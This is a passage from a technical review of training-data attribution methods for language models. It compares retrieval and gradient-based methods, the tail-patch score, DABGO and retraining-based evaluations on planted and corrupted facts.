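Jiao and colleagues' results only partly support their description of the task as one where retrieval and retraining agree. For the largest model, representation similarity and the cosine between gradients had nearly identical recall, but 20.2 percent of the false answers remained after removing the examples chosen by representation similarity, compared with 1.0 percent for gradient cosine. For Llama-3.2-1B, representation similarity had more than twice BM25's recall but did worse than BM25 after retraining.

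The missing control is a bigger problem here than on FTRACE-TREX because these questions were selected as ones the original models answered falsely. The training set had around 60 altered statements per entity, so removing ten left most of the evidence in place. It would be surprising if the removal alone eliminated 70 to 90 percent of the false answers. Much of the drop probably came from retraining, because a small model that rarely adopts the substitution may adopt it for different questions each time it is trained.

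The groups of questions were also small. Judging by the size of the dataset, Pythia-1B had only about 25 questions, so LESS's lead of 0.9 points over representation similarity on that model amounts to less than one question. The cosine's result on Llama-3.1-8B is much more convincing because that model had roughly 120 questions, and its share of false answers fell to the level of a model that never saw the altered statements.

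No training example says that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The labelled sources are statements about other things with the same wrong answer, so this tests tracing an answer pattern rather than a planted fact across different wordings. Gradient-based methods succeeded here, which fits their behaviour on FTRACE-TREX, where they also picked examples that teach a pattern.

### What one extra training step measures

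Retraining a model with billions of parameters for every fact would cost far too much. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested TrackStar on their model of 8 billion parameters, they added training instead of removing it. They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on the passages that a method had ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. This rise is the tail-patch score. If θ is the model's parameters and η is the learning rate, then

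θ′ = θ − η Σ ∇L(d)

tail-patch score = p(answer | θ′) − p(answer | θ)

where the sum runs over the chosen passages.

TrackStar compresses each gradient into a shorter list φ and scores a passage by

score(d, q) = cos(R^(−1/2) φ(d), R^(−1/2) φ(q))

R is a matrix used in place of the Hessian, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks gradients along the directions in which they are usually large. As in the normalised form of TracIn, the cosine does not depend on the length of the resulting vector.

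TrackStar's passages had higher tail-patch scores than BM25's, although fewer of them stated the fact. Many shaped the model's general predictions about a relation or a name, much like the FTRACE-TREX examples whose removal made the model worse at predicting other facts with the same relation. Both removal and added-training experiments therefore suggest that the documents that support a fact can differ from those that influence the model's prediction of it.

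The tail-patch score, however, favors gradient-based methods. For a small step, the rise in the answer's log-probability is approximately η times the plain gradient product, summed over the passages. Methods that compare gradients therefore estimate something close to the score, whereas BM25 measures word overlap. BM25's lower score shows that training on its passages now would help the model less, but not that they contributed less during the original training.

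Added training and removal measure different things because another training step on a document the model already knows well changes the model little. Suppose a model gives "Tarnquist" a probability of 0.40 for one Port Velmora query. It has nearly memorised the obituary, so another step on it raises the probability only to 0.41. It has not memorised a long profile that repeats her surname, so a step on that raises the probability to 0.46, giving the profile a tail-patch score six times as high. But removing the profile and retraining might lower the probability only to 0.38, while removing all the supporting documents could lower it to 0.01.

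### Comparing the extra step with full retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literary books. Each model then generated texts, and the attribution methods ranked the training passages for each text.

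Their method, DABGO, works backwards from the generated text x. It makes two copies of the model, trains one to make x more likely and the other to make it less likely, then compares how well the copies predict each training passage:

score(d, x) = |L(d; θ₋) − L(d; θ₊)|

L(d; θ₋) is the loss on the passage d for the copy that assigns x a higher probability, and L(d; θ₊) is the loss for the other copy. DABGO assumes that if training on x changes how well the model predicts d, then training on d also changed how likely the model is to produce x. The method avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but it has to run both copies over the whole training collection.

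Berdoz and colleagues redefined the tail-patch score as the absolute change in probability, as a percentage of the original probability. They reported results for different numbers of top-ranked passages. Gecko is a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 10 passages | Books, 1 passage | Books, 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
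| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

The percentages are large because each query is a whole text, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Raising each token's probability by 1 percent makes a 100-token text 2.7 times as likely.

Berdoz and colleagues found that BM25 did much better than TrackStar on Wikipedia, the reverse of what Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found. With ten passages, TrackStar did no better than a random choice. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models, used generated sentences instead of single facts as queries, and left out the part of TrackStar's Hessian approximation that adapts to the type of query. Any of these differences could have caused the reversal.

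Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the change, which someone looking for the source of an answer needs to know. A passage that lowers the probability of a text by half counts as much as one that raises it by half. In the Port Velmora example, a document crediting Lind with the lighthouse could score as highly as the encyclopedia entry, because both change the probability of "Tarnquist".

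Shared phrases may have helped DABGO too. For a generated sentence that describes ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", DABGO's top passage contains exactly those words. A test with held-out wording would show whether DABGO can find a source without shared phrases.

To check the tail-patch results, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four generated texts and retrained the book model from scratch. The removed passages made up 0.1 to 0.6 percent of the training set. The loss on the generated texts rose most when they removed DABGO's passages, and they conclude that the tail-patch score is a valid substitute for retraining.

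Four texts are too few to support that conclusion. All of them came from the book model, where the passages mostly share style rather than facts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score works for fact tracing. It shows only that the same method came first on both measures. A better test would be to calculate both measures for many separate selections and check how closely they agree. Five methods applied to 50 planted facts would give 250 selections. Supporting documents that the model had nearly memorised would be the most useful cases, since the two measures are most likely to differ on them.

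### Why the methods choose different documents

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) measured how much attribution methods agree. They applied 12 methods to 35 fine-tuned models, covering seven base models and five datasets. The methods compared examples by their gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

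One test used only one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75 percent accurate only when both methods used the same kind of information. Among methods that used different kinds of information, only word matching and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible.

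The disagreement on FTRACE-TREX also appeared on other datasets and across model families, including on the corrupted facts that Jiao and colleagues created. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the rankings and found that BM25 often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates, while methods based on gradients or embeddings grouped examples with a similar structure or type of response. This is consistent with gradient-based methods finding documents that teach an answer pattern.

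Even gradient-based methods can disagree about which documents to remove. Plain gradient comparisons predicted the pairwise choices of a Hessian-based method well, but the average rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. This can happen if they rank documents in a similar order for some queries and in the opposite order for others. The prediction test is fitted separately for each query, so the fit can reverse the scores where needed, but positive and negative correlations cancel out in the average. A researcher who removed the top documents from a reversed ranking would delete the ones that the other method considers most harmful to the answer.

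Schoenegger and Roth used 1,000 random documents per model, most of which probably had little to do with any particular query. Disagreement about the order of irrelevant documents matters less than disagreement about the top ten. They also didn't remove any documents, so their results show that the methods measure different things but not which one best predicts the effect of retraining.

### The parts each experiment lacks

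A full test of attribution with planted facts would teach the model something new through differently worded documents, remove the documents that a method names, retrain, and ask about each fact in several ways. None of these experiments does all of that:

| Experiment | Facts new to the model | Differently worded sources | Removal and retraining | Several phrasings of each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
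| FTRACE-TREX, in *TRAK*, and by Yu and colleagues | Real facts the model first got wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrupted facts, by Jiao and colleagues | False answers about real entities | No source states the tested fact | Yes | No |
| Generated texts, by Berdoz and colleagues | No planted facts | Not controlled | Four literary texts | No |
| CATT, by Yu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | One format, different inputs |
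| FakeWiki, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, five |

FakeWiki doesn't report which facts the models had learned, so it would need that measurement as well as a retraining step. CATT already has the measurement, and its datasets are small enough to retrain on many times.

The invented functions in CATT would be a poor first choice for a removal experiment. With log-odds and the top ten tokens, several gradient-based methods find the same documents as BM25, so removing their selections would have the same effect. The sorting rules would be a better choice because BM25 and EK-FAC select different documents for them. BM25 finds every supporting document, so retraining without its selection would show the full effect of the labelled sources. EK-FAC finds only 55 percent of them on average, and retraining without its selection would show whether the other documents it picks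 had helped the model learn the rule.
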